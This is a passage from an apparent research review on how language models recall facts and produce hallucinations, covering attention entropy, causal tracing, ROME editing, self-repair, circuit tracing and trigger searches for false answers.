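Mixing can also make one cue look like several. If earlier layers have copied the same fact about the Colosseum to five later tokens, a head that attends to all five appears to combine five cues even though it gets the same fact from each token.

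### Length of the text

Raw entropies are hard to compare across texts of different lengths because the maximum entropy rises from 2.30 for 10 tokens to 6.91 for 1,000. In the tests of HeadEntropy, the average context ranged from about 26 tokens for trivia questions to about 1,242 for questions with supporting passages, giving maximum entropies of 3.26 and 7.12.

Like the maximum weight, entropy depends on the number of tokens. Suppose one token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. With ten tokens, the entropy is 0.34. With a thousand, it is 6.40, even though the match is just as good, because the 999 weak matches together receive most of the weight. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, entropy can rise on the wrong answers for this reason alone.

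Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log N, is a common remedy, but it can introduce a different error. A head that splits its weight equally between "Colosseum" and "country" has an entropy of 0.69 in a prompt of any length. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.30 for ten tokens and 0.10 for a thousand, as if the head had become more selective. The maximum of HeadEntropy's measure, 1 − Σw², changes less with length, from 0.96 for 26 tokens to 0.999 for 1,242, but a long tail of weak matches still raises the score. Comparing answers of equal length, given to questions of equal length, is safer.

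Sink measures have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads tend to pass their sink threshold in longer texts, so they recommend measuring with a fixed number of tokens, such as 64.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights can explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined classifiers in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and a single attention layer weights its hidden states. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

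Neither was generally true. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based estimate of how much the output depends on each word was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts from two newsgroups. Replacing the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately raised both correlations to about 0.65. This suggests that the recurrent network's mixing of information between words was at least partly responsible for the low correlations.

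Shuffling the attention weights among the words often barely changed the output. In one review containing "what a waste of time", the model's attention was mainly on "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception, because moving the attention changed the output considerably when a patient's record indicated diabetes. This was probably because a few words were strong evidence by themselves.

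Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network, so replacing them by hand produces a combination that a trained model might never use. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding another set shows only that attention is not the sole possible explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter claim that it provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

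They also tested whether the tasks needed attention. When all words had equal weight, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news article task. If the weights hardly matter in a task, shuffling them without changing the output is not evidence against attention.

Finally, they trained whole models to give the same outputs as the original while attending differently. They succeeded on several tasks, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then passed the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On anaemia diagnoses, the original and alternative weights did equally well. The original weights therefore usually contain information about which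 words matter.

The reply convincingly defends attention as partial evidence, but it doesn't help much to decide between one association and several. If one association dominates, the other contributions were not needed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter do not claim that attention can show this. The diabetes result is more useful because it comes from shifting the attention and observing the output, which changes strongly if it depends on a few decisive words.

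The dispute largely concerned models that classify texts, not models that generate them, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes. Later results from transformers support the caution. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a transformer trained on a number theory problem, with a sequence of numbers as input. The position with the largest causal effect on the output received almost no attention, while one of the two positions with the most attention was not among the ten most important. Attention correctly showed that positions with prime numbers mattered, but not which of them mattered most.

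*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model that uses attention-like weights to choose among the outputs of earlier layers. In the feed-forward parts, the tokens' initial vectors had less than half the weight of the current layer's input, but removing them did about five times as much damage as removing that input. These weights apply to layers rather than tokens, but they can also be misread as measures of importance.

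### Measuring contributions to the answer

A measure that bears on the choice has to combine the weight, the copied vector and the candidates' logits. Let u be the vector with which the model compares the final hidden state to score a candidate. Apart from the final rescaling, the amount that token j adds to the lead of "Italy" over "Spain" through one head is

contribution = wⱼ × f(xⱼ) · (u for Italy − u for Spain)

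Chughtai and colleagues use this method, which they call direct logit attribution by source token. A sink with a short vector gets a small value, and so does a long vector that raises both candidates equally. Summing each head's contributions over all tokens shows how many heads matter, and summing each token's contributions over all heads shows how many positions matter. These counts can differ. If twenty heads each add 0.2 by reading from "Colosseum", the contributions are spread over many heads but come from one token.

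Attention patterns are still of some use by this standard. Chughtai and colleagues classified heads by whether their contribution came mainly from the subject or from the relation, and the attention patterns agreed well with this classification. However, their prompts were short, and they selected heads with large contributions, which excludes most idle heads.

The next step is to measure how concentrated the contributions are by finding the smallest number of them that keeps "Italy" ahead of every serious rival. As with the removal of cues, comparing "Italy" with a single rival is not enough, because in the two-head example one head supplies the whole lead over "Spain" and the other the whole lead over "Rome". The smallest number is two in that example, and would be one if the "Colosseum" head added 4 to "Italy".

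Entropy requires shares between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly when some contributions are negative. For example, if three heads add +10, −9 and +1 to a lead, the total is 2 and the largest contribution is 500% of it. One solution is to keep all the negative contributions and count how many positive ones are needed to outweigh them. In this example, the +10 is enough.

Source-token contributions have the same mixing problem, because the part assigned to "country" may include information that came from "Colosseum". Chughtai and colleagues consider the method reasonable for short prompts but warn that it may mislead in longer ones, where models can store information on tokens in between. Feed-forward parts also add to the logits, and their contributions have no source token. Most importantly, the method measures only direct effects. A head may add nothing to the score of "Italy" but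 supply information that a later head needs to find "Colosseum". Its direct contribution would be zero, yet switching it off could change the answer.

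## Tracing and switching off the parts that produce a correct fact

To capture indirect effects as well as direct ones, researchers change a part of the model while it runs and observe what happens to the answer. Some influential early work of this kind looked for the place in the network that stores a fact. Finding a single place would have favoured the single-association account.

### Causal tracing

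Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for that place in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
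3. In the restoration run, the noise remains, but the experimenter resets one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

The effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

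Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model detect the subject and add information that training has linked to it. Attention then copies the sum of these additions to the last token. This account also combines the outputs of several layers, but all of them respond to the same cue, the subject, so it is closest to a single association spread across several layers.

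Causal tracing can't test whether the relation is a separate cue, because it adds noise only to the subject and leaves the relation intact in all three runs. The hidden state at layer 15 includes what earlier layers added, so restoring it doesn't show that layer 15 supplied the fact. The pattern also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers matter more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

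### Editing a fact

If a feed-forward layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should change the model's answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which could, for example, make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v.

To find the key, ROME records the layer's internal activity at the last token of "Space Needle" and averages it over several texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the matrix:

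new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer returns exactly the new value when it receives the old key.

On 10,000 factual questions, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's success rate alone is weak evidence that it had found where the model stores facts. The evidence would be stronger if edits worked best where tracing locates the fact.

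Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there works. They compared the two for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. At layer 6, which the editing method ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

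The edits behind these figures achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing results were somewhat related to success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

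Successful editing is therefore poor evidence for the single-association account. It shows that one strong association can produce an answer, but the original answer may still have come from several weaker contributions that the edit overrides. Chughtai and colleagues cite a related concern that ROME may only be adding a "loud" fact.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completes correctly. Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention scores between the last token and chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens no weight. They applied it to nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J,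 because information could otherwise pass in the layer before or after.

Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking the relation had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject, whichever came first in the prompt. Information can still reach the last token indirectly through unblocked tokens, so these figures don't measure the full contribution of either cue.

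Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps. Early feed-forward layers first enrich the subject's last token with many related concepts. For "Iron Man", the words that best matched this token's hidden state included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads then use this information to extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject.

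To test the third step, they checked whether any layer's attention output, by itself, ranked the model's eventual answer first. In GPT-2 this happened for 68.2% of prompts. The share fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the relation, so extraction depends on both cues. If the relation works as a query that selects one property of the subject, then both cues are required, but they could still be triggering a single association as a pair.

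In at most about 10% of all prompts, the answer ranked first in the output of a feed-forward layer but not in that of any attention layer. That leaves at least a fifth in which the model answered correctly although the answer did not rank first in any single attention or feed-forward output. For these prompts, the answer seems to rank first only when the outputs of several layers are added together, though reading a layer's output as a ranking of words is approximate.

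### Heads for the subject and heads for the relation

Chughtai and colleagues found that a subject's properties other than the one requested often influence the output, which they should do very little if the relation selected only the requested property. When Pythia-2.8b completed their Colosseum prompt, it ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country with no obvious link to the Colosseum, and Rome is linked to it but isn't a country. One would expect this ranking if the model added a list of countries to a list of things associated with the Colosseum.

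The evidence comes from 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, such as the sport a person plays or the company behind a product. The researchers kept a prompt only if the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, and it usually had the highest. For each prompt, they also listed other things associated with the subject and other possible answers to the relation, to measure whether a component raises the right answer specifically or a whole group of words.

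They then divided each attention head's direct contribution to the right answer between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens, and averaged the results over all prompts with the same relation. In a subject head, the contribution from the subject is more than ten times the contribution from the relation. In a relation head, the reverse is true. All other important heads are mixed heads. The researchers concede that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary. They also classify heads separately for each relation, so one head can belong to different types on different questions.

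Each subject head retrieves one kind of fact about the subject. One responds to basketball players with "basketball" but doesn't respond to other sports. Such heads can "misfire" by retrieving a fact that wasn't requested, such as Michael Jordan's country. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases where a head's attention depended on the relation in the way Geva and colleagues proposed, all involving countries.

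Relation heads, by contrast, mainly promote the type of answer the prompt asks for. When the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the most important relation head ranks "games" first, "soccer" sixth and "basketball" only 31st. Transferring the outputs of the top five relation heads from one athlete's prompt to another's did not reduce performance on average, so these outputs hardly depend on the athlete. Feed-forward layers at the last token also raise the scores of many sports or countries without favouring the right one.

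Mixed heads draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. One mixed head adds 0.397 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject's tokens and 1.026 from the relation's tokens. The relation's tokens add more to "games" (1.082), but the subject's tokens favour "basketball" by a larger margin, so the head's total is highest for "basketball", at 1.427 against 1.354 for "games".

### How well the evidence meets the three conditions

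Chughtai and colleagues count an answer as coming from combined cues only if several components of different kinds independently raise the right answer's logit and reinforce one another. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. The logit is measured relative to the average word in the vocabulary, and the shares leave out several components that lowered it.

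Relation heads and feed-forward layers together supply over half of the lead of "Italy" over an average word, but they raise "Spain" about as much as "Italy". They therefore do little to separate the two countries, though they help "Italy" score higher than "Rome". The four shares show that the model uses several mechanisms, but because they are measured against an average word, they don't show how much each mechanism contributes to the lead over a close competitor such as "Spain".

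The team also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits while letting later parts of the model receive its normal output. The table converts three results into typical probabilities of the right answer, assuming the reported loss uses natural logarithms.

| Relation | Nothing removed | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without feed-forward layers |
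|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Plays the sport of | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

For countries, every mechanism matters. For sports, the subject heads hardly matter, presumably because mixed heads carry most of the information about the athlete, and for nutrients, the relation heads hardly matter. So the mixture of mechanisms depends on the question, though the country result comes from only seven prompts. We also can't tell from a fall in the right answer's probability whether a wrong answer became more likely than the right one, which is where the two accounts differ.

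There is good evidence for two different kinds of contribution, but not for four. Subject heads favour things linked to the subject, while relation heads and feed-forward layers both favour possible answers to the relation.

Independence holds less well, since mixed heads can pick up information about the subject from the relation's tokens. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, relation heads also picked up this information. One of them raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. After the team blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the same head produced a similar list of sports for every player. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so the clean separation in Pythia-2.8b may not hold in them.

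The contributions reinforce one another on the right answer, but it is less clear whether each is insufficient alone, as the integration account requires. When the researchers applied some subject heads directly to the enriched Colosseum token, "Italy" ranked first in the output, ahead of "Rome". These heads rank the answer correctly by themselves, although their contribution may be too small to outweigh what the rest of the model adds to the wrong answer, "Albania". Settling this would require counting the necessary contributions for each prompt, and the published results are only averages.

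### Self-repair

Chughtai and colleagues cut only the direct path to the logits because removing a whole component can cause later ones to compensate, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed this between whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B and named it the hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and to text like that used in training. They replaced a head's output with its output on other text, at the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and it varied greatly from head to head.

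An example shows how this distorts the results of tests that remove one part at a time. Suppose a head adds 3 points to Italy's lead, a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 1.5, and everything else subtracts another 0.5. The lead is 1. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts its 1.5 points, so the lead becomes −0.5. The measured loss is 1.5 points, only half of what the head contributes directly. A dominant association could therefore look like one modest contribution among several.

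The neuron in this example is a counterweight rather than a backup, which would hold a second copy of the answer and keep "Italy" ahead. A third possibility is that removing a large contribution shortens the final hidden state, so the normalisation step before the logits scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to this step and part to neurons that stop suppressing the answer once the head is removed.

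Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights explain most of what looks like repair. Instead of only switching a neuron off, they vary its value along a scale they call the dose. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value on a statement, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between them:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − value) / (value on the opposite statement − normal value)

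Switching a neuron off can be a surprisingly strong intervention on this scale. If the neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2. This pushes the neuron beyond its usual value for a false statement, which is more than just removing the evidence that the statement is true.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later components followed roughly straight lines between doses of +1 and −1. If these components responded only once the signal disappeared, their responses would stay flat at first and then rise suddenly. The researchers tested 81 components, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted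 the responses at intermediate doses fairly well.

This supports the view that much apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the normal run. Selecting by vocabulary could affect the proportion of counterweights, and all of these results concern a single true-or-false judgement. Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights in a circuit of GPT-2 small, but they leave open whether the result extends to models that write longer answers.

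### A few neurons behind a verdict

The same experiments at first seem to provide strong evidence for a single dominant part. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that gave a different answer for the same relation, and used only pairs that the model judged correctly. They found one "core" neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two in each of the other models. Swapping the core's values between the true and false statements reduced the models' margin in favour of the right verdicts by 53 to 57%, which they describe as the core's share of the effect.

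But a swap removes the core's push towards the right verdict and adds a push towards the wrong one. Suppose the core contributes c to the margin, the rest of the model contributes r, and the contributions add. The swap then changes the margin from r + c to r − c, a fall of 2c. In Llama the margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so c is about 2.06, or 26% of the original margin. The same calculation gives 27 to 28% for the other three models.

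A quarter of the margin is a lot for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands, but the core doesn't dominate, because the average margin stayed positive even when the core pushed the wrong way. The core neuron in Llama is in layer 18 of 32, by which point earlier layers may already have combined information about the subject, the relation and the proposed answer. Its output could therefore depend on several cues.

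### Several routes to the same fact

The minimal sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found can be read as routes to a fact. To see how deep a route has to go, they froze the subject's hidden state at one layer and used it in all later layers. LLaMA 3.1, which has 32 layers, still answered correctly, on average, when the state was frozen at about the fifth layer or later. To test a set of layers, they gave the skipped layers hidden states from a different subject. For example, if the prompt asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, the skipped layers received hidden states for Bill Gates, and the selected layers had to produce "German" even though the others carried information that favoured "English".

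A search for a second route to each fact found one for 80% of the facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen3. For about a third of the facts, combining the beginning of one route with the end of the other also produced a working route. These numbers are probably too low, because the search didn't try every combination of layers. It is unclear whether the models use the second route when nobody interferes.

One control experiment fits the integration account better. The team gave the later layers the subject's final hidden state, but replaced the subject's earlier states with those of the other person. LLaMA then failed to produce the right answer for 44.5% of the facts. The final state was therefore often not enough, and necessary information must have passed from the subject to other tokens at earlier layers.

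Redundancy may also explain why tracing results don't predict which edits will work. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes a step the computation has to pass through, even if the model stores the original fact elsewhere.

### Circuit tracing in a larger model

The experiments above treat heads, neurons or layers as units, although a single one can serve several purposes. Circuit tracing instead uses features as its units. Features are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a stand-in built from these features. They mapped which features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested parts of the map by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

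In the map for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital and led to "Austin". A more direct route also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer "Austin" therefore drew on both the chain through Texas and the direct route, as well as the features for naming a capital. The map alone doesn't show whether the direct route would have been enough by itself.

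The same work found features that mark a name as known and suppress the model's default tendency to decline questions about a person. The model therefore answers questions about Michael Jordan, but for an invented name these features stay weak and it declines. Sometimes they activate for a familiar name even though the model can't produce the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Whether the model answers can therefore depend on the familiarity of a name, which carries no information about which answer is true.

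Circuit tracing takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to "Dallas" rather than to another word. It gave the team satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Plain recall and tempting falsehoods

Almost all of this evidence concerns plain recall. Meng, Geva, Hase, Chughtai, Hochman and their colleagues worked with facts that the model already gets right, or nearly right in the case of Chughtai and colleagues. Their prompts had competing answers, such as "Albania" and "Rome", but none was a popular misconception. Some of the correct answers may not even come from recall, since Saynova and colleagues identified shortcuts in such prompts.

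Ahmad and colleagues compared true statements with false ones, but they drew each false answer from those that fit other subjects, so it was usually of the right type but not especially tempting. Their models also judged a supplied answer rather than producing one. The Karpathy example is closer to the problem of truthfulness, but there the model favored the false answer.

A researcher could apply the method of Chughtai and colleagues to the question about cracking knuckles. They would take cases where a model avoids the misconception, measure how much each head and feed-forward layer adds to the true answer and to "arthritis", and check whether one contribution is enough to keep the true answer ahead. Because of self-repair, they would also have to remove these parts in combination, not just one by one.

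## Experiments that set one cue against another

Some researchers taught a model one answer and put a different one in the prompt. Others edited prompts or training data so that a common association competed with a rarer one. These experiments show when one cue overrides another, and some suggest that false answers depend on fewer cues than true ones.

### A stored code against a code in the prompt

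Liang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct random five-digit codes for entities with names such as E000836. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how chosen parts of the model behave. The attention-score adapter changed the query and key matrices, so it could change where heads attend. The value adapter changed what heads copy, the feed-forward adapter changed the feed-forward layers, and the combined adapter changed all of these parts.

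The team trained each adapter in two ways, either with the same wording for every question or with 53 wordings, some of which began with an irrelevant remark. It then measured how often the model recalled a trained entity's code and how often it correctly read an untrained entity's code from the prompt. Without an adapter, the model read the code correctly more than 99% of the time.

| Adapter | Recall, one wording | Reading, one wording | Recall, many wordings | Reading, many wordings |
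|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 100% | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 100% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward | 100% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

A model trained with one wording recalled the codes perfectly only in that wording, and recalled none when the word order changed or the prompt gave only the entity's name. When the prompt supplied a different code for a trained entity, the model never produced the stored code with any adapter. It copied the prompt's code in 99.5% of cases with the attention-score adapter but in only 59% with the feed-forward adapter, where the remaining answers matched neither code. In a separate test of instructions, the model gave the stored code in none of 360 trials, even when told to rely on its own knowledge.

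Training the feed-forward layers with many wordings had the opposite effect. The model recalled every code in any wording but could no longer read one from the prompt, which Liang and colleagues call context deafness. This shows that a stored association can keep a model from using another cue. It doesn't show that ordinary training causes this, because the training here never rewarded the model for using a code in the prompt.

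Even then, the stored code did not consistently determine the model's output when the cues conflicted. The model got about 77% of the first digits right, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit. The entropy of its output probabilities over the ten digits stayed flat throughout, so the model remained equally confident as its accuracy fell.

When the links conflicted with another cue, the model never followed them after one kind of training, but followed them for most of the first digits after another. It could recall the links perfectly in both cases, so perfect recall without a competing cue is poor evidence that an association would prevail over one.

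Liang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to interference that builds up from digit to digit. Some of the fall would happen even without interference, because after one wrong digit the answer so far no longer matches the stored code. Suppose each digit has a 77% chance of being right if all earlier digits were right, and a 10% chance otherwise. The fifth digit would then be right 34% of the time. A fall to near chance is steeper than this, but its size is uncertain. In another test with 50 conflicts, 32% of the whole codes were correct, so at least 32% of the fifth digits were correct too.

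### Basins and the distance to them

To locate the basins in which, on their theory, hidden states settle during recall, the team took the final layer's hidden state just before the first digit and averaged it over several wordings of the same question. This gave each entity a centre, mᵢ. For a new question with hidden state h,

geometric margin = the smallest distance |h − mᵢ| to any centre

A small geometric margin indicates a close match, as does a large retrieval margin. The team also recorded the gap between the nearest centre and the second nearest, which is more like the retrieval margin. The table gives averages for the feed-forward adapter trained with many wordings.

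| Question | Correct | Geometric margin | Gap | Output entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entity | 100% | 22 | 111 | 0.00 |
| Trained entity, new wording | 100% | 35 | 97 | 0.00 |
| Trained entity, different code in the prompt | 32% | 102 | 40 | 0.11 |
| Untrained entity | 0% | 133 | 9 | 0.38 |

The geometric margin separated trained from untrained entities perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 compared with 0.981 for output entropy. It worked much less well for conflicts, where no measure taken before the first digit predicted correctness with an AUROC above 0.75. In 96% of conflicts, the hidden state was closest to the right entity's centre, yet most of the answers were wrong.

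Separate basins also seem unnecessary for recall. After training with one wording, the feed-forward adapter recalled all 1,600 codes in that wording, but the geometric margin separated trained from untrained entities with an AUROC of only 0.434. Liang and colleagues suggest that an adapter with enough capacity can store codes in a more distributed way. If so, one basin per fact is only one possible result of training.

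The team then tested the model without any adapter on 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents. The geometric margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, while output entropy reached only 0.622. But the team had built the centres only from the 149 questions the model answered correctly, so each correct question had a centre made from hidden states for the same fact, and no wrong question had one. With that setup, the margin could separate even two randomly chosen groups of questions if only one group had centres.

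A fairer test takes the centres from one kind of question and applies them to another. Centres for capitals gave an AUROC of 0.528 on continents and 0.171 on languages, where the right answers were usually further from the centres than the wrong ones. The geometric margin reached 0.858 on TruthfulQA, but the team again took the centres from the correct answers, and only 59 of the 817 answers were correct. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may produce a common misconception from a well-formed but misleading basin, in which case a small distance to the basin would indicate recall rather than truth.

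They also tried an energy measure, which differs from the score-based energy defined earlier. It uses the hidden state and the matrices that determine what each head copies, and it weights each head by the last token's attention to itself. It separated trained from untrained entities best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.868. By layer 29, where the geometric margin reached 1.000, its AUROC had fallen to 0.651. The researchers think the early signal comes from slight changes that the adapter made to how the model processes trained names. The early-layer energy differences in *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* could likewise reflect how familiar the words are.

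### Two cues that agree

When a model learns a random code for an entity, only the entity's name distinguishes the correct code from the others. Natural facts can have more than one cue. A model that has learned that the Colosseum is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy can link the Colosseum to Italy either directly or through Rome. The random codes show that one association can be enough for a correct answer, but not that models usually recall natural facts this way.

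One experiment partly fills this gap by giving the model two cues for the same code. The researchers put a trained entity's correct code in the prompt, so both the prompt and the adapter supplied it. For comparison, they used untrained entities, whose codes appeared only in the prompt. All adapters in this test had been trained on a single wording.

| Adapter | Code in the prompt only | Same code in the prompt and in the adapter |
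|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 99.5% | 100% |
| Values | 92% | 53% |
| Feed-forward | 39% | 63% |
| Combined | 30% | 20% |

With the feed-forward adapter, the second cue raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, almost entirely at the fifth digit. When the code was only in the prompt, this adapter typically caused the model to get the last digit wrong after copying the first four correctly, for example writing 93819 for 93810. Liang and colleagues suggest that, for a trained entity, the four copied digits trigger the stored code, which then supplies the fifth. If so, the model combines the two cues over several steps.

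With the value adapter, however, accuracy fell by almost 39 points when the cues agreed, perhaps because both cues have to pass through the same altered matrix. Each result with two cues comes from only 30 entities, so the 63% has a standard error of about 9 points. Calculating the interaction between the cues would also require measuring the accuracy of the stored code alone in exactly the same wording, and using log-odds instead of counts of correct answers.

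### Triggers in edited prompts

Sun and colleagues start from errors that models make without special training. To find the trigger that they expect to dominate such an error, they use a search with three steps:

1. They make 512 altered versions of the prompt by replacing random tokens with tokens that have similar initial vectors. "Born", for instance, may become "died" or "founded".
2. For each token of the original prompt, they compare how often the hallucination appears in versions that contain the token with how often it appears overall. If it appears in 40% of the versions with the token and in 5% of all versions, the strength Ψ is log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1.
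3. They keep the 20 best candidates, extend each by one more token, score them again, and repeat until the trigger reaches the chosen length.

To test a trigger, the researchers kept it in the prompt and filled the rest with random tokens, words chosen by BERT or GPT-4o-mini, or whole sentences written by ChatGPT. They then counted how often the same hallucination came back. The questions covered seven tasks, including biographies, scientific references and the names of software packages.

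Triggers half as long as the prompt reproduced the hallucination in 46.5% of cases in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and in 42.5% in Olmo-7B. The best competing methods for choosing words reached 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper given only its web address and described a different, much more famous paper on an algorithm called Adam. Fragments of the address were enough to make it describe the same wrong paper, even when they appeared in the middle of a story about a cat.

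Olmo-7B's training text is public, so the team could calculate, for each trigger, what share of the documents containing it also contained the hallucinated answer. Triggers with a higher share tended to reproduce the hallucination more often (a correlation of 0.72), which supports the idea that these errors come from learned links between triggers and false answers.

The evidence that a single association dominates is weaker. A trigger that makes up half the prompt may contain several cues that add up, and the search doesn't test whether its parts would work separately. In more than half the cases, the hallucination did not return, so the rest of the original prompt probably mattered too. Some of the false answers may also be common whatever the prompt contains, which the reproduction rate doesn't take into account. On questions with numerical answers, Llama repeated the error in 87% of cases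 with the team's triggers, but also in 58% with words chosen by attention weight alone.

The theory behind the method is compatible with both accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent many subsequences as nearly perpendicular vectors, so that each can add its own amount to a logit. The proof does not establish how large the biggest contribution is compared with the others.

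Some errors may have no dominant trigger. If the true and false answers have similar support, or neither has much, chance may decide which one the model outputs. Liang and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits when models answered TriviaQA questions wrongly, and their data suggest that such near-ties are common in small models. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average gap was 0.86, so the top token was typically only about 2.4 times as probable as the second. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the average gap was 3.01, or a factor of about 20. The second token may sometimes begin another form of the same answer, and a large gap doesn't reveal how many cues produced it. But a small gap makes it less likely that one false association outweighed all the other cues.

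### Popular knowledge against rare knowledge

Zhang and colleagues give knowledge overshadowing a formal definition. Condition A in a prompt overshadows condition B if the model would give nearly the same answer without B:

P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A)

When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, Olmo-7B gave a list that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The condition "AI scientist" influenced the answer, but "female" was too weak to exclude them.

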